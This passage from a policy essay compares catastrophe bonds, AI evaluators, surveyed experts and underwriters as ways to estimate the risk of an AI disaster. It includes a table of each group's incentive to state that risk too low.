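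Investors put up the money before any disaster, so they can't escape their loss by going bankrupt. An investor who accepts too low a coupon will lose money on average. But the fund manager who makes the decision may have different incentives. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the manager has about a four in five chance of going ten years without a loss, and may collect a bonus in each of those years.

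It is also hard to infer a probability from the coupon, which covers the expected loss plus a premium for investors. A 12 per cent coupon implies an expected loss of 2 per cent if the premium is five times that loss, but 4 per cent if it is twice the loss. Both multiples are within the historical range that AI Frontiers gives. Investors may demand a larger premium because an AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time. This would make the risk look higher than it is, which is the safer error for a regulator.

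Other features of the bond could make the risk look too low. Investors can lose only what they paid in, so a $500 million bond would have the same price whether the worst disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. They also wouldn't charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to bear the loss. And the price reflects only events that meet the bond's definition of a disaster. AI Frontiers discusses definitions based on court awards, measurable events or losses across the industry. A developer that helped write a narrow definition could get a low coupon even from honest investors.

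### Who gains from a low number?

| Who states the number | Reward for being right | Does the reward survive a catastrophe? | Gain from stating it low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators (Abaluck) | None specified, but the agency can select them on validation events | Not applicable | No, unless they collude or the agency rewards quiet years |
| Surveyed experts and developers (Trout) | Payment for answers more common than predicted | Yes, because it comes first | Independent experts no, developers yes |
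| Underwriters (Carpenter and colleagues) | None tied to accuracy | Not applicable | Not directly, but it depends on their other business |
| Bond investors (AI Frontiers) | Profit if the coupon exceeds their losses | Yes, up to the sum invested, if markets and courts still function | No, but fund managers may |

Investors have the strongest financial reason to avoid a low estimate, but their estimate covers only disasters small enough for a bond to pay out. For larger disasters, Abaluck's evaluators seem the most promising of the four, because they have no fee to reduce and would see far more of the evidence than an underwriter or an outside expert.

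All four proposals would still depend on the developer for information. A developer that wanted a low estimate could withhold a failed safeguard test instead of understating a probability. Withholding a result would be easier to punish than a low guess, because an auditor can prove that a document exists.
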